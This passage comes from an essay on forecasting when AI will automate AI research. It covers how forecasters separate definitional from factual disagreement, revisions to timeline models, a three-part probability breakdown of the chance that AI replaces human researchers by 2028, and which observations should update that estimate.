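Forecasters can separate disagreement about definitions from disagreement about the world by giving probabilities for each other's events. Suppose Ana gives 60 per cent for ability by 2028 and Ben gives 20 per cent for use, an apparent gap of 40 points. If Ana gives 30 per cent for use, 30 of those points came from the definitions and 10 from different beliefs about the world.

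The same exercise narrows the gap between Clark and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. AI could become able to build its successor in 2028 and still do worse than good lawyers or teachers for years. But a gap of 22 years would be surprising if each successor were much better than the last. Anyone who accepts both dates must therefore expect either that progress will slow after AI can do AI research or that other occupations will be much harder to automate than AI research.

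Forecasters also disagree about the same event. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. Lifland and colleagues had brought their dates forward after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

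Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Records from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that the tasks AI can manage in real work are much shorter than those it manages on benchmarks, because real work is messier than tasks a computer can mark. The length of real OpenAI tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Another year of the same records could settle much of this disagreement.

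Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what length of task would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, by estimating how long the speed-up minus 1 takes to double. If programmers now worked 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, and the excess of 0.5 doubled every six months, they would work nine times as fast in two years. This measure is closer to actual work, but errors in programmers' estimates of their own speed would carry over into the forecast date.

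Detailed forecasts can be checked earlier. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, included many predictions for that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. The original average gave each category equal weight. Giving each prediction equal weight would also have raised it to 75 per cent. Forecasters should therefore choose the weights when they make the predictions.

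AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, but within a year the group had moved its dates much earlier again. Publishing these revisions makes the forecasts easier to assess, but the size of the changes suggests that any single date needs a wide margin.

### A forecast in three parts

A forecaster can estimate the chance of use by the end of 2028 by splitting it into three parts. These probabilities are invented:

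- AI has the ability by then: 0.5.
- If it does, running it costs less than keeping people: 0.8.
- If both are true, the law permits a developer to remove people, and one does so: 0.6.

The answer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24.

If ability were certain, the answer would double to 0.48. If permission and choice were certain, it would rise to 0.40, and if cost were certain, to 0.30. Ability has the largest effect because it starts with the lowest probability. The uncertainty in each estimate matters too. If ability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the answer ranges from 0.19 to 0.29. If permission and choice could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, it ranges from 0.08 to 0.36, and more research on AI's abilities would do little to narrow that second range.

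Some evidence supports a high figure for cost. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. That is enough to run 20 million AI researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. But the estimate depends on an expert-level system costing no more to run than today's systems.

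Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier parts have come true. A forecaster might put the general probability of permission at 0.6, but she needs the probability in a world where AI can already replace researchers cheaply. Governments in that world might be alarmed enough to require human approval, which could lower the figure to 0.3 and the answer to 0.12. Or rivalry might be so intense that developers would remove people as soon as they could, which could raise the figure to 0.8 and the answer to 0.32.

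Forecasters can make a similar mistake when they borrow a probability that depends on a condition. The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, for example, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a forecaster puts the chance of ability at 60 per cent without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one, and the chance of a slowdown at 30 per cent, her overall figure for ability should be 48 per cent. A slowdown would probably also make governments less willing to let developers remove people, so it affects two of the three parts.

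The list also leaves out some routes. A developer might remove people to move faster even if AI cost more, which would make 0.24 too low. Adding conditions can also make the estimate too low. Two more at 0.8 each would reduce it to 0.15, even if the original conditions already covered them.

### Observations that should change the forecast

| Observation | Direction | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
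| AL5 work appears | Ability and use become more likely, especially if a whole line of research reaches AL5 | Trivial tasks, or a person who still chooses the goal |
| The AL4 share levels off while models improve | A plateau becomes more likely | Work moving up to AL5, or a change in the list of tasks |
| Human pay per unit of research rises | People are probably scarce and still needed, so a fall to zero soon becomes less likely | Companies bidding for the same few researchers |
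| Corrections dry up and quality holds | Training needs people less, so a low share becomes more likely | Users who have stopped noticing mistakes |
| AI chooses research problems that later prove productive | Ability becomes more likely and any plateau is likely to be lower | Problems that people had already shortlisted |

To measure human pay per unit of research, a company could divide what it pays its researchers by the points its best model gains on the capabilities index. If pay rose from $300 million to $600 million in a year while the annual gain rose from 15 points to 20, pay per point would rise from $20 million to $30 million. Chan and colleagues want data on how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, as do Cunningham and colleagues. Outsiders could use that breakdown to see whether pay was rising because people were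 the bottleneck or because everything had become more expensive.

An AI's ability to choose productive problems takes the longest to observe. A laboratory could have its researchers and an AI system each submit 50 problems, pick 20 at random from each list, and give every project the same budget without revealing who proposed it. Outside experts would judge the results a year later. If the AI's problems led to results as good as those from the researchers' problems, that would remove one of the strongest remaining reasons to think people are needed.

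A forecaster can also decide in advance how much each observation should change her forecast. Suppose she starts at 24 per cent for use by the end of 2028. She thinks auditors have an 80 per cent chance of finding a whole line of research at AL5 by the end of 2027 if that forecast will come true, and a 20 per cent chance if it won't. If the auditors found one, she would multiply her odds by four, which would raise her forecast to 56 per cent. If they had enough access to find one and didn't, she would divide her odds by four, which would lower it to 7 per cent.
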